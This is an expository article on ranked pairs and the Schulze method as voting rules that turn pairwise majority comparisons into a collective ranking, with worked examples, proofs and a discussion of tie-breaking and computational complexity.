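# Ranked Pairs and the Schulze Method as Ways of Turning Majority Preferences into a Ranking

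## Majority comparisons, cycles and the problem of ranking

Ranked pairs and the Schulze method are two rules for combining voters' rankings of the same alternatives into one collective ranking. They come from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. Both start by counting, for every pair of alternatives, how many voters prefer each one to the other. This count is enough to determine the ranking when there are only two alternatives, but with three or more, the majorities can form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Every possible ranking then contradicts at least one majority, and the two methods differ in how they choose which majorities to override.

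### From ballots to links

Take an election with 21 voters and four alternatives, the first that Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, works through. The list of all the voters' rankings is the *profile*:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | a > c > d > b |
| 2 | b > a > d > c |
| 4 | c > d > b > a |
| 4 | d > b > a > c |
| 3 | d > c > b > a |

To compare a with c, go down the list and add up the voters who place a higher. The groups of 8, 2 and 4 (the second group of 4) do so, which makes 14, and the other 7 voters place c higher. The same count for every pair gives a table of pairwise counts, in which each cell holds the number of voters who prefer the row alternative to the column alternative:

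| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| **b** | 13 | – | 6 | 2 |
| **c** | 7 | 15 | – | 12 |
| **d** | 11 | 19 | 9 | – |

The *margin* of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. Where that margin is positive, x beats y, and a *link* x→y records the victory along with its margin. Six pairs give six links:

| Link | Votes | Margin |
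|---|---|---|
| d→b | 19–2 | 17 |
| c→b | 15–6 | 9 |
| a→c | 14–7 | 7 |
| b→a | 13–8 | 5 |
| c→d | 12–9 | 3 |
| d→a | 11–10 | 1 |

The links, drawn as arrows between four points, form what voting theorists call a margin graph. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method use only this graph, so each method gives the same result for any two profiles that share it. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, cite a theorem of McGarvey and Debord that any set of margins comes from some profile if the margins are all odd or all even. One can therefore describe an example by its margins, without listing the ballots.

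The first simplifying assumption is that every voter ranks every alternative, without ties. If n people vote and N of them prefer x to y, then n − N prefer y to x, and the margin is 2N − n. A link with more winning votes then always has a larger margin, so either number can be used to measure the strength of a link. With incomplete ballots, the choice of measure can matter. A 50–45 victory, for example, has more winning votes than a 40–10 victory but a much smaller margin. Schulze allows for several such measures and notes that all the reasonable ones coincide when every ballot is complete and strict. Holliday and Pacuit (2020) also assume strict ballots in *Split Cycle*, to avoid a choice that does not affect their main results.

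The second assumption, unless stated otherwise, is that no pair ties and no two links have the same margin. Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025) call such profiles "uniquely weighted" in *The River Method* and remark that equal margins are rare when there are enough voters. Equal margins are common in a committee of seven. An odd number of voters at least excludes tied pairs, because every margin is then odd and cannot be zero.

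### When the majorities run in a circle

A *linear order* ranks every pair of alternatives without ties. It is transitive, so if x ranks above y and y ranks above z, then x ranks above z. Each ballot is a linear order, but the majority preferences between pairs of alternatives may not form one.

Majority preferences need not form a ranking, as an example with three voters shows. Suppose the first ranks a > b > c, the second b > c > a and the third c > a > b. By two to one, the voters prefer a to b (the first and third), b to c (the first and second) and c to a (the second and third). A ranking that put a above b and b above c would also have to put a above c, but the majority prefers c to a. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) gives this profile as the canonical case of the contradiction. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle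 because a different pair of voters makes up each majority. The paradox is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who wrote about it in 1785.

A *path* from x to y is a chain of links that leads from x to y without passing through any alternative twice, and the *strength* of a path is the margin of its weakest link. In the 21-voter election two paths lead from a to b. The path a→c→b has strength 7, and a→c→d→b has strength 3, because c→d is its weakest link. This is so even though b beats a when the two meet directly. A path that closes on its starting point is a *cycle*, and the election has three of them:

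- a→c→b→a, with margins 7, 9 and 5
- a→c→d→a, with margins 7, 3 and 1
- a→c→d→b→a, with margins 7, 3, 17 and 5

All three cycles include a→c, since c is the only alternative that a beats. Any ranking of the four alternatives places at least one of them above an alternative that beats it.

Theorists have names for alternatives involved in comparisons that look decisive enough that most people would want any ranking to respect them. A *Condorcet winner* beats every other alternative head to head, and a *Condorcet loser* loses to every other one. The 21-voter election has neither, because each of the four alternatives wins at least once and loses at least once. The *Smith set* is the smallest non-empty set of alternatives whose members all beat every alternative outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that alternative. Here it contains all four, because the third cycle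 passes through every alternative, so no smaller group beats everything outside it. An alternative is *Pareto-dominated* when every voter prefers some other alternative to it, which is a much stronger condition than losing a majority comparison. Although b loses a comparison 19–2, it is not Pareto-dominated, because two voters put it first.

### Condorcet's weakest majority

Condorcet also proposed a way to resolve the paradox for three alternatives, which was to keep the two largest majorities in the cycle and drop the smallest.

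Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, describes one of Condorcet's examples, in which 33 of 60 voters prefer a to b, 42 prefer b to c, and 35 prefer c to a. These majorities form a cycle, with margins of 6, 24 and 10. Dropping a→b, which has the smallest margin, leaves b→c→a, so the ranking is b > c > a.

Condorcet justified this by probability. He supposed that one ranking is correct and that voters are trying to find it, like jurors judging a fact. Suppose also that each voter judges each pair independently and gets it right with the same probability p, greater than one half. Sixty voters comparing three pairs make 180 pairwise votes. If s of them agree with a given ranking, then the probability of seeing exactly these votes when that ranking is correct is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(180 − s). The larger s is, the more likely the ranking. By Young's count, b > c > a has 104 votes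 on its side, a > b > c has 100, and the other four rankings have between 76 and 94. The three majorities together hold 33 + 42 + 35 = 110 votes, but a ranking must reverse at least one of them. Reversing a majority loses exactly its margin, so the most likely ranking reverses the weakest one and loses 6 votes.

Young concedes that one can quibble with the realism of these assumptions. Readers who think that votes express preferences, with no correct answer behind them, will reject the probabilities entirely. They can still defend the rule by arguing that if the group must override some majority, it should override the smallest one.

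With three alternatives, the proposal determines the whole ranking, because a cycle uses all three pairs and removing one link leaves a chain. Brandt and colleagues point out that many later rules, including ranked pairs and the Schulze method, pick the same winners as Condorcet's when there are three alternatives.

This can break down with four alternatives, because cycles can overlap. In the 21-voter election, the weakest links of the three cycles are b→a, d→a and c→d. Removing all three leaves no comparison between d and a or between d and c. But if we start with the three-way cycles and remove b→a and d→a, we also break the four-way cycle, which runs through b→a, so c→d need not be removed. Both procedures remove the weakest majority in a cycle, but they differ on whether the majority for c over d counts.

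We cannot tell from Condorcet's text which of these readings is correct. Brandt and colleagues call his extension to four or more candidates vague and ultimately elusive, and Young thinks Condorcet became confused at this point and did not get the correct answer. The abstract of Young's earlier *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), however, credits Condorcet with a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking. Later attempts to interpret Condorcet produced several rules, which Tideman collects in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987). Duncan Black suggested choosing the alternative whose worst defeat is the smallest, a rule now called minimax. Young first proposed scoring each alternative by the largest group of ballots among which it would be the Condorcet winner. He later settled on the ranking with the greatest total support, which extends the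 probability argument to any number of alternatives.

These readings can put different candidates first. In the 21-voter election, minimax chooses d, whose worst defeat has a margin of 3, compared with 5 for a, 7 for c and 17 for b. But the ranking with the greatest total support is a > c > d > b, which reverses links with margins totaling 5 + 1 = 6, while every other order reverses a total of at least 7.

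### A winner or a ranking

Minimax selects a winner, whereas Young's rule ranks all the alternatives. A ranking always supplies a winner, the alternative at the top, but knowing the winner does not supply a ranking. Suppose that the three voters of the paradox all place a new alternative e above a, b and c. Then e is the Condorcet winner and nobody would dispute its victory, but a, b and c still form a majority cycle.

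The two tasks also differ under Condorcet's own assumptions. According to Young's 1988 abstract, the Condorcet winner is not always the alternative most likely to be best. In some situations, the points rule of Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda gives a sharper estimate. It scores each alternative by adding up how many others each voter ranks below it.

Ranked pairs and the Schulze method can each be used to rank the alternatives or to choose a winner. Tideman's ranked pairs procedure builds a complete ranking and declares the top alternative the winner. Schulze's definition gives a set of potential winners and an order that may leave some pairs unranked. But Tideman and Schulze both presented their methods mainly as ways of electing one winner, and most of the literature judges them that way.

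### Where the two methods came from

The economist Nicolaus Tideman opens his article with an election he won at the age of twelve. He was running for class treasurer against Michelle, and he also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He received 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If every supporter of each girl had ranked the other girl second, the two would have been *clones*, meaning alternatives that every voter ranks next to one another. Tideman wanted a rule under which adding or removing a clone could not change the result in this way.

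He examined thirteen existing rules and found only two that met the condition, both with other faults. One was the alternative vote, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots. It can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, and a winning candidate can lose because a voter ranked that candidate higher. The other was Thomas Schwartz's GOCHA rule, which declares a tie whenever there is a cycle at the top.

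Minimax handles pairs of clones but can fail when there are three. In one of Tideman's examples, with 27 voters, w, x and y are clones. w beats x by 9, x beats y by 13, y beats w by 5, and each of the three beats z by 3. Every clone loses to another clone by more than 3, while z never loses by more than 3, so minimax elects z, even though z is a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to every other. If w were removed, x would beat both remaining candidates and win.

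Tideman proposed ranked pairs as a remedy in the same 1987 article. T. M. Zavist had arrived at a corresponding procedure at about the same time. Tideman showed that clones did not affect his rule when certain ties were absent, and he conjectured that this was true in general. In *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, Zavist and Tideman (1989) made the rule independent of clones in every case, but they had to add a particular tie-breaking rule.

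Markus Schulze also started from minimax. By his own account, he proposed his method in 1997 to people interested in the mathematics of elections, and an internet mailing list on election methods discussed it that year and the next. He wanted to fix three faults that others had found in minimax. It can elect an alternative from outside the Smith set, it is vulnerable to clones, and it can choose the same alternative after every voter reverses their ranking, which makes that alternative both the best and the worst. Schulze describes his method as only a slight modification of minimax, and cites random simulations in which the two agreed in almost 99% of cases.

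Private organisations began using the Schulze method well before most theorists had written about it. Debian, which produces a widely used version of the Linux operating system, adopted it in June 2003 by 144 votes to 16. Schulze now counts more than 200 organisations that use it. Many authors call it "beat path", after the chains of victories it compares.

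## How ranked pairs builds a linear order

Ranked pairs takes the majorities one at a time, from the largest to the smallest, and keeps each one that is compatible with those it has already kept. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the links by margin, largest first.
2. Go down the list and accept each link, unless it would close a cycle with links already accepted. In that case, reject it.
3. Rank x above y whenever a path of accepted links leads from x to y.

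The 21-voter election has only six links. The last column shows how many of the 24 possible linear orders agree with every link accepted so far.

| Link | Margin | Decision | Orders left |
|---|---|---|---|
| d→b | 17 | accept | 12 |
| c→b | 9 | accept | 8 |
| a→c | 7 | accept | 3 |
| b→a | 5 | reject: a→c→b already leads from a to b | 3 |
| c→d | 3 | accept | 1 |
| d→a | 1 | reject: a→c→d already leads from a to d | 1 |

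The accepted links contain the chain a→c→d→b, so the order is a > c > d > b. Alternative a wins although it loses to both b and d head to head. (The Schulze method elects d from the same six links.)

In this run, the majority for c over d counts because ranked pairs rejects b→a before it reaches c→d, and a rejected link cannot be a reason to reject another.

Tideman originally described the procedure in terms of the last column. He starts with all the possible rankings and strikes out those that disagree with the largest majority, then those that disagree with the second largest, and so on. If none of the remaining rankings agrees with a majority, he ignores that majority. He stops when one ranking is left, which here happens before he gets to d→a. The two descriptions are equivalent because a link closes a cycle exactly when no ranking agrees with both it and all the accepted links. Checking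 for cycles is more practical, since ten alternatives already have more than three million possible rankings.

### Why there is always exactly one order

Suppose no pair ties and all margins are different. Take any two alternatives x and y, where x beats y. If the procedure accepted the link x→y, that link is a path of accepted links from x to y. If it rejected x→y, it did so because accepted links already led from y to x. Accepted links can't lead in both directions, because they would then contain a cycle, and the procedure never accepts a link that closes one. So step 3 ranks every pair in exactly one direction.

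The ranking is also transitive, because a path from x to y and a path from y to z combine into a path from x to z. It is therefore a linear order. Since the margins are all different, the links can be sorted in only one way and each step allows only one decision, so the order is unique.

Aazami and Bray (2025) also point out in *p-Orderings* that every alternative in the order beats the one directly below it. This follows from the same argument. If x stands directly above y, a path of accepted links leads from x to y. Any other alternative on that path would stand between them in the order, but none does, so the path must be the single link x→y. In the example, a beats c, c beats d and d beats b. An alternative can still lose to one further below it, as a does to d and b.

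### What the order minimises

An order *overrules* a link x→y when it ranks y above x. For any order, write down the margins it overrules, from largest to smallest. Here are the lists for five of the 24 orders:

| Order | Margins overruled |
|---|---|
| a > c > d > b | 5, 1 |
| d > a > c > b | 5, 3 |
| a > d > c > b | 5, 3, 1 |
| c > d > b > a | 7 |
| d > b > a > c | 9, 3 |

We compare the lists like words in a dictionary. The order with the smaller first number is better. If the first numbers are equal, we compare the second numbers, and so on. If one list runs out first, its order is better. The first three orders in the table all have 5 as their first number, and all the others overrule a margin of at least 7. Of the three, a > c > d > b has the smallest second number, so it is the ranked pairs order.

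Any order other than the ranked pairs order has a worse list of overruled links. Let x→y be the largest link that only one of the two orders overrules, and suppose the ranked pairs order overrules it. Then the procedure rejected x→y because larger accepted links led from y to x. The other order treats all the larger links in the same way, so it respects that path and also ranks y above x. But then both orders overrule x→y, which contradicts the choice of link. So the other order overrules x→y, and its list is worse at the first place where the two lists differ.

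Tideman explains the rule in these terms, as a comparison that moves to the second-largest overruled majority when the largest are equal. His formal definition, however, uses only the largest. Applied literally to the 21-voter election, it cannot separate the three orders whose largest overruled majority is 5, and it would declare a tie between a and d, although his algorithm elects a alone. Lamboray (2009) proved an equivalence that does carry the comparison further. Kenneth Arrow and Hervé Raynaud had earlier defined "prudent orders" as those whose largest overruled majority is as small as possible, and the example has three. Lamboray showed that ranked pairs selects from the prudent orders by a natural refinement of the same comparison. He concluded that the main difference between the two rules is a monotonicity condition, which concerns how the result responds when an alternative gains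 support.

### From counting majorities to ranking them by size

The dictionary comparison gives absolute priority to larger majorities. An order that overrules a single margin of 7 is worse than one that overrules a hundred margins of 5. Other rules allow several small majorities to outweigh a large one, and Aazami and Bray put these rules and ranked pairs on a single scale. They choose a positive number p, raise each overruled margin to the power p, and add up the results. The order with the lowest total is the *p-ordering*. (They also take the p-th root of the total, which does not change which order is lowest.)

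In the 21-voter election, only two orders can have the lowest total of overruled margins. One is a > c > d > b, which overrules majorities with margins of 5 and 1. The other is c > d > b > a, which overrules only the majority with a margin of 7.

| p | a > c > d > b: 5^p + 1^p | c > d > b > a: 7^p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.24 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 26 | 49 |
| 5 | 3,126 | 16,807 |

As p approaches 0, every positive number raised to the power p approaches 1, so the total approaches the number of overruled majorities, whatever their size. The order that overrules the fewest is the Slater order, here c > d > b > a. At p = 1 the total is the sum of the overruled margins, and minimizing it gives Young's ranking with the greatest total support, usually called the Kemeny or Kemeny–Young order. In this election, a > c > d > b has a lower total than c > d > b > a once p exceeds about 0.76.

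The Kemeny and ranked pairs orders happen to agree here, but changing two margins separates them. If c→d rises from 3 to 11 and d→a from 1 to 3, ranked pairs still gives a > c > d > b, which now overrules margins of 5 and 3. At p = 1 these total 8, while the total for c > d > b > a is still 7, so Kemeny puts c first. At p = 2 the totals are 34 and 49, so a is first again.

Aazami and Bray prove that if all margins are different and none is zero, each election has a value p* such that the p-ordering equals the ranked pairs order for every p from p* upwards. This is because a large enough power makes each margin count for more than all the smaller ones combined. Minimising the total then means respecting the largest link, then the next largest if possible, and so on, which is the ranked pairs procedure. With the original margins, p = 2 just fails this condition, because 9² = 81 is less than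 7² + 5² + 3² + 1² = 84, but p = 3 meets it for every margin. The condition is sufficient for the two orders to match but not necessary, as the early switch at 0.76 shows. The general formula in their proof gives an even higher p* of nearly 30 for this election.

Ranked pairs corresponds to large finite values of p, not to infinite p. When p is infinite, only the largest overruled margin matters, so the three prudent orders tie again.

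Aazami and Bray also justify the choice of powers. Suppose we score each overruled margin by a continuous, nondecreasing function of its size. Suppose also that multiplying every margin by the same number, as when each voter casts ten identical ballots, multiplies every score by a common factor. They show that only constant multiples of powers satisfy these conditions. This explains why the scale uses powers, but it gives no reason to prefer one end of the scale to the other.

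Tideman concedes that it may seem inappropriate to satisfy one majority at the cost of any number of slightly smaller ones, but he thinks a rule based only on margins must do this to be unaffected by clones. In the example, we can replace b with two clones that each beat a by 5 and lose to c and d by the same margins as b did. Every order that keeps a first then overrules two margins of 5 instead of one. With p = 1, the totals become 11 for the order with a first and 7 for the order with c first, so cloning the last-placed alternative changes the winner from a to c. The winner also changes with p = 2, where the totals are 51 and 49. For any fixed p, enough clones of b will defeat a. Under ranked pairs the number of clones makes no difference, because no number of margins of 5 can override a margin of 7.

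Readers who care little about clones may still find the Kemeny rule more natural, particularly if they accept Condorcet's assumption that each vote is a piece of evidence. On that view, majorities of 5 and 3 together are stronger evidence than a majority of 7.

### Stacks

We can also recognise a ranked pairs order, without running the procedure or comparing it with other orders, by checking whether it is what Zavist and Tideman call a *stack*. An order is a stack if, for every link y→x that it overrules, there is a path from x to y that moves only downwards through the order and whose strength is at least the margin of y→x.

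The order a > c > d > b overrules b→a, which has margin 5, but the downward path a→c→b has strength 7. It also overrules d→a, which has margin 1, but the downward path a→c→d has strength 3. Each path is stronger than the link it opposes, so the order is a stack. The order d > a > c > b is not a stack, because it overrules c→d, which has margin 3, and the only downward path from d to c is d→a→c, which has strength 1. The Slater order c > d > b > a also fails, because it overrules a→c, which has margin 7, and the strongest downward path from c to a is c→b→a, which has strength 5.

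Zavist and Tideman proved that the stacks are exactly the orders that ranked pairs can produce. Every order it produces is a stack, because the procedure rejects a link only when a path of accepted links runs the other way, and it accepted those links earlier, so none of them has a smaller margin. Conversely, the procedure can produce any stack if, among links with equal margins, it considers those that agree with the stack first. It accepts every link that agrees with the stack, because these links all point downwards and cannot form a cycle. By the time it reaches a link that disagrees, it has accepted every link in the reply, so it rejects the disagreeing link and ends with the chosen stack.

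A stack therefore comes with a justification for every majority it overrules. If supporters of b complain that more voters prefer b to a, for example, one can answer that a beats c and c beats b, both by larger margins. So ranked pairs can overrule a link only if a path at least as strong leads from the link's loser back to its winner. Links with no such path are the Split Cycle defeats, which the Schulze method must also respect.

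### Equal margins

In the three-voter paradox, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by a margin of 1. Because the margins are equal, the votes don't determine the order in which to consider the links. Ranked pairs accepts the first two links it considers and rejects the third, so the result can be a > b > c, b > c > a or c > a > b, depending on which link comes last.

Tideman's original version of ranked pairs considers every way of sorting links with equal margins, collects the resulting orders, and declares a tie among the alternatives at the top of them. If it reaches pairs that tie exactly, all the remaining orders count as winners. This makes the rule *neutral*, meaning it treats all the alternatives alike. The general approach is called "parallel-universes tie-breaking" because each way of breaking the ties is followed separately.

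The other version fixes a tie-breaking sequence in advance. The procedure then always returns one order, but the sequence favours some alternatives over others. If two voters rank x and y in opposite ways, for example, a fixed tie-break has to put one of them first. Brill and Fischer note in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method* that researchers often confused the two versions, and that some published proofs about ranked pairs contained errors as a result.

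Neutrality also makes ranked pairs vulnerable to clones, contrary to Tideman's conjecture. Zavist and Tideman showed this with an election of nine voters and seven candidates, two of whom, b and b′, are clones. Candidate a can win when both are on the ballot but not when b′ leaves. Candidate f beats a by 3, the largest margin in the election, and c beats a by 1. To overrule the defeat by f, a needs the path a→d→e→b′→f, in which every link has margin 3. To overrule the defeat by c, a needs the path a→b→c, in which both links have margin 1. With two clones, some tie-break places b near the top of the order and b′ near the bottom, so both paths are available. Without b′, b has to stand below d and e to block f, which leaves it too low to block c, so c wins.

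Zavist and Tideman break ties with the ranking of one voter. Where a pair ties exactly, that voter's preference decides it. Where several pairs have the same margin, they write each pair with the voter's preferred member first, then sort the pairs by the voter's ranking of the first members, and then of the second members. Because every voter ranks clones next to one another, this sequence never separates them, and Zavist and Tideman proved that the resulting rule is fully independent of clones. But one voter now has more influence than the others. Brill and Fischer observe that drawing this voter at random restores equal treatment of both voters and alternatives, but makes the result depend partly on chance.

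### How hard it is to find the winner

When no margins are equal, or when a fixed sequence breaks the ties, ranked pairs is easy to compute. An election with n alternatives has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each requires only checking whether a path already runs the other way. The number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the input, so the problem is in the class P and is usually considered tractable.

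The neutral version is harder because k equal links can be sorted in k! ways, and trying them all soon becomes impossible. Finding one valid order and its winner is still easy, since any tie-break gives them, and a proposed order can be checked by testing whether it is a stack. But Brill and Fischer prove that deciding whether a particular alternative can win under some tie-break is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can answer the question in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Deciding whether an alternative is the only winner is just as intractable.

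Their proof turns a logical formula into an election. Each variable in the formula becomes a cycle of four alternatives whose links have margins 4, 2, 4 and 2. Ranked pairs accepts both links with margin 4, so it must reject one of the links with margin 2, and the tie-break decides which. One choice stands for "true" and the other for "false". A special alternative d loses to one further alternative for each clause of the formula, and the only chains of victories from d back to these alternatives run through the surviving margin-2 links. So d can win exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

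The construction needs many equal margins, which real elections seldom have. Brill and Fischer expect few ties when voters greatly outnumber alternatives, so the winners should usually be easy to find. Ties are more likely when a small committee ranks many options. For such cases, *Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (Wang, Sikdar and colleagues, 2019) presents search algorithms that explore the possible tie-breaks and abandon branches that cannot produce a new winner. On synthetic and real data, these algorithms were faster overall than an integer-programming solver.

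The River method, a close relative of ranked pairs, avoids the problem. It also goes down the list of links, but it skips a link if the losing alternative already has an accepted defeat. *Conquering the Multiverse* (Malanowski, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds every alternative River can elect under some tie-break. Considering links one at a time is therefore not enough by itself to make a neutral rule hard to compute.

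Determining the ranked pairs winner with a fixed tie-break is a problem in P. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (Csar, Lackner and Pichler, 2018) stated that this problem is P-complete, but the original proof contained an error. Zack Fitzsimmons, Zohair Raza Hassan and Edith Hemaspaandra found the mistake and supplied a correct proof, which appears in the 2025 revision. P-complete problems are the hardest in P to speed up with parallel computing. If many processors working in parallel could solve one of them very quickly, they could do the same for every problem in P, which researchers generally believe is impossible.

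The corrected proof starts from a known P-complete problem that closely resembles ranked pairs. In that problem, a procedure goes through a list of arrows in a fixed order and adds each one unless it closes a cycle, and the task is to decide whether it adds a certain arrow u→v. The proof turns this into an election by splitting u→v in two, with a new alternative, 0, in the middle. The link 0→v has the largest margin of all, and u→0 takes the original arrow's place in the order. All of 0's other comparisons are ties, which the tie-break decides in favour of 0. So 0 wins exactly when ranked pairs rejects u→0, which happens exactly when the original arrow would have closed a cycle.

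This has no practical importance for ordinary elections, since twenty candidates produce only 190 pairs, which any computer can process immediately. It matters for data sets such as the music charts that Csar and colleagues used to test the Schulze method, which had up to 18,400 alternatives and 160 million links. At that size it is useful to divide the work among many machines, as the Schulze method allows. Ranked pairs is much harder to divide because the decision on each link may depend on the decisions on all the larger ones.

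## How the Schulze method builds a ranking

Ranked pairs accepts or rejects each link based on those it has already accepted, whereas the Schulze method considers each pair of alternatives separately. For x and y, it compares the strongest path from x to y with the strongest path from y to x. The alternative at the start of the stronger path ranks higher.

P[x,y] is the strength of the strongest path from x to y, or 0 if there is no path. The method ranks x above y if P[x,y] > P[y,x] and leaves them tied if the two numbers are equal. An alternative wins if no other alternative ranks above it.

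### The table of strongest paths

In the 21-voter election, d beats a by a margin of only 1, but the path d→b→a has strength 5. In the other direction the only path is a→c→d, with strength 3. So P[d,a] = 5 and P[a,d] = 3, and d ranks above a. The full table, read from the row to the column, is:

| P | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| **b** | 5 | – | 5 | 3 |
| **c** | 5 | 9 | – | 3 |
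| **d** | 5 | 17 | 5 | – |

The next step is to compare each number with its mirror image across the diagonal. The numbers in d's row are larger in all three comparisons (5 to 3, 17 to 3 and 5 to 3), so d comes first. Alternative a ranks above b and c, by 7 to 5 each time, and c ranks above b by 9 to 5. The order is d > a > c > b.

This order overrules two majorities. One is b→a, which ranked pairs also overrules. The other is c→d, which has a margin of 3 and is overruled because the path d→b→a→c is stronger, with a strength of 5.

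A sceptic can be convinced that d belongs above a without a list of every path. Schulze points out that it is enough to show a path from d to a and a division of the alternatives into two groups that no path of equal strength can cross in the other direction. Here the path is d→b→a, with strength 5. One group contains a, b and c, and the other contains only d. The only link from the first group to the second is c→d, with margin 3, so every path from a to d has strength 3 at most.

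### Filling in the table by computer

Listing all the paths soon becomes impractical, because their number grows explosively with the number of alternatives. A standard procedure from the 1960s, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, avoids this. It starts with P[j,k] equal to the margin of the link j→k, or 0 if there is no such link, and then runs three nested loops:

```
for each alternative i
    for each alternative j other than i
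        for each alternative k other than i and j
            P[j,k] = max( P[j,k], min( P[j,i], P[i,k] ) )
```

Each round of the outer loop allows one more alternative, i, as an intermediate stop. The best path from j to k either avoids i, in which case the table already has its strength, or consists of a path from j to i followed by one from i to k. The table is complete once the loop has used every alternative as i.

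In the example, allowing *a* as a stop creates the paths *b→a→c*, with strength 5, and *d→a→c*, with strength 1. Allowing *b* raises *P[d,a]* and *P[d,c]* from 1 to 5 and creates a path from *c* to *a*. Allowing *c* creates paths from *a* to *b*, *a* to *d* and *b* to *d*, while allowing *d* changes nothing.

With n alternatives there are n(n − 1)(n − 2) updates, so the running time grows with the cube of n. Four alternatives require 24 updates, and a hundred require 970,200. Schulze warns that a single pass may miss some of the strongest paths if the loop over intermediate stops is not the outermost one.

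Checking whether one alternative wins takes less computation, since it needs only the paths that start or end there. Dijkstra's algorithm finds these in time proportional to n². Schulze therefore suggests first testing the alternative whose worst defeat is smallest, because it nearly always wins.

### Why the relation is transitive

Since the method decides each pair separately, one might worry that its decisions could form a cycle, as majority decisions do. They can't, because paths can be joined together. If we follow the strongest path from x to y and then the strongest path from y to z, the weakest link on the whole route is the weaker of the two weakest links. The route may visit some alternative twice, but cutting out the loop only removes links, so what remains is at least as strong. Therefore

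min(P[x,y], P[y,z]) ≤ P[x,z],

and the same holds for any three alternatives in any order.

Suppose x ranks above y and y ranks above z, so P[x,y] > P[y,x] and P[y,z] > P[z,y]. Schulze's proof that x ranks above z has two cases.

If P[x,y] is at least as large as P[y,z], the inequality gives P[y,z] ≤ P[x,z]. Applied to the route from z through x to y, it also gives min(P[z,x], P[x,y]) ≤ P[z,y]. But P[x,y] is larger than P[z,y], so P[z,x] must be the term that is no larger. Putting these together,

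P[z,x] ≤ P[z,y] < P[y,z] ≤ P[x,z].

If P[x,y] is smaller than P[y,z], the first inequality gives P[x,y] ≤ P[x,z]. The route from y through z to x gives min(P[y,z], P[z,x]) ≤ P[y,x], and since P[y,z] is larger than P[y,x], it follows that

P[z,x] ≤ P[y,x] < P[x,y] ≤ P[x,z].

Either way P[x,z] > P[z,x], so x ranks above z.

This also guarantees a winner. If we start from any alternative and keep moving to one that ranks above it, transitivity means that we never return to an alternative we have left. Since there are finitely many alternatives, we must reach one that has nothing above it.

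### Ties without equal margins

When all margins differ, ranked pairs always produces a linear order. The Schulze method may not. Take four alternatives with these links:

| Link | Margin |
|---|---|
| d→a | 12 |
| d→b | 10 |
| a→c | 8 |
| b→c | 6 |
| c→d | 4 |
| a→b | 2 |

The strongest path from a to b is a→c→d→b, with strength 4, which is stronger than the direct link. The only path from b to a is b→c→d→a, which also has strength 4. So a and b tie, although more voters prefer a to b. The strongest paths from d to a, b and c have strengths 12, 10 and 8, and the strongest path back from each has strength 4, so d ranks first. Both a and b rank above c, because their strongest paths to c have strengths 8 and 6, while those from c to them have strength 4. The final ranking is d first, a and b tied for second, and c last.

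Ranked pairs accepts the first four links, rejects c→d and accepts a→b, which gives d > a > b > c.

The tie arises because c→d is the weakest link in both strongest paths. When all margins differ, two alternatives can tie only if their strongest paths to each other share a weakest link.

Suppose that x and y tie in this way, and let u→v be the link they share. After v, both paths continue with links stronger than u→v, so v has such a path to x and another to y. Neither x nor y can have an equally strong path to v. If x had a path to v made of links stronger than u→v, it could continue from v to y, and P[x,y] would be greater than the strength of u→v. The same is true of y. So v ranks above both x and y. By the same argument in reverse, u ranks below both.

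When all margins differ, two tied alternatives therefore always have another alternative above them and another below them. So the winner is unique, and a tie of this kind needs at least four alternatives. In the example, v is d and u is c.

Schulze concludes that, for a fixed number of alternatives, the proportion of profiles without a unique winner approaches zero as the number of voters grows. The same reasoning doesn't apply to ties further down the order, because they can occur even when no margins are equal.

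The Schulze method's result cannot always be arranged in levels, with tied alternatives sharing a level. Csar and colleagues describe it as such an arrangement, which mathematicians call a weak order. The four-alternative example fits that description, but others do not. With five alternatives, let the links be e→a 20, e→b 18, e→c 16, a→d 14, b→d 12, c→d 10, c→a 8, d→e 6, a→b 4 and b→c 2. Then b ties with both a and c, because the strongest paths in each direction share d→e as their weakest link. But c ranks above a, by 8 to 6, so b cannot be on the same level as both.

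Equal margins can also produce several winners. In one of Schulze's examples, three voters rank a > b > c > d, two rank c > b > d > a, two rank d > a > b > c, and two rank d > b > c > a. The method places b above c and d above a but ties every other pair, so b and d both win. Adding one d > a > b > c ballot makes d the only winner, and adding one b > c > d > a ballot instead makes b the only winner. Schulze proves that for any tied winner, there is a single ballot that would make that candidate the only winner if added.

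### Completing the order

Some uses of the method need a full ranking, so Schulze adds a tie-breaking procedure. If the strongest paths between two alternatives share their weakest link, he forbids that link and compares the strongest paths that remain. He repeats this as long as the paths share a weakest link, until one alternative ranks above the other.

In the four-alternative example, forbidding c→d leaves the direct link a→b as the only path from a to b, and b has no path to a. So a ranks above b, and the completed order is d > a > b > c, the same as under ranked pairs. In the five-alternative example, forbidding d→e leaves a and c each with a path of strength 4 to b, while b's strongest path back to each has strength 2. The completed order is e > c > a > b > d.

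Different pairs may require different forbidden links, but the earlier proof of transitivity assumes that all paths use the same set of links. Schulze works through the possible combinations separately and shows that the completed relation is still transitive.

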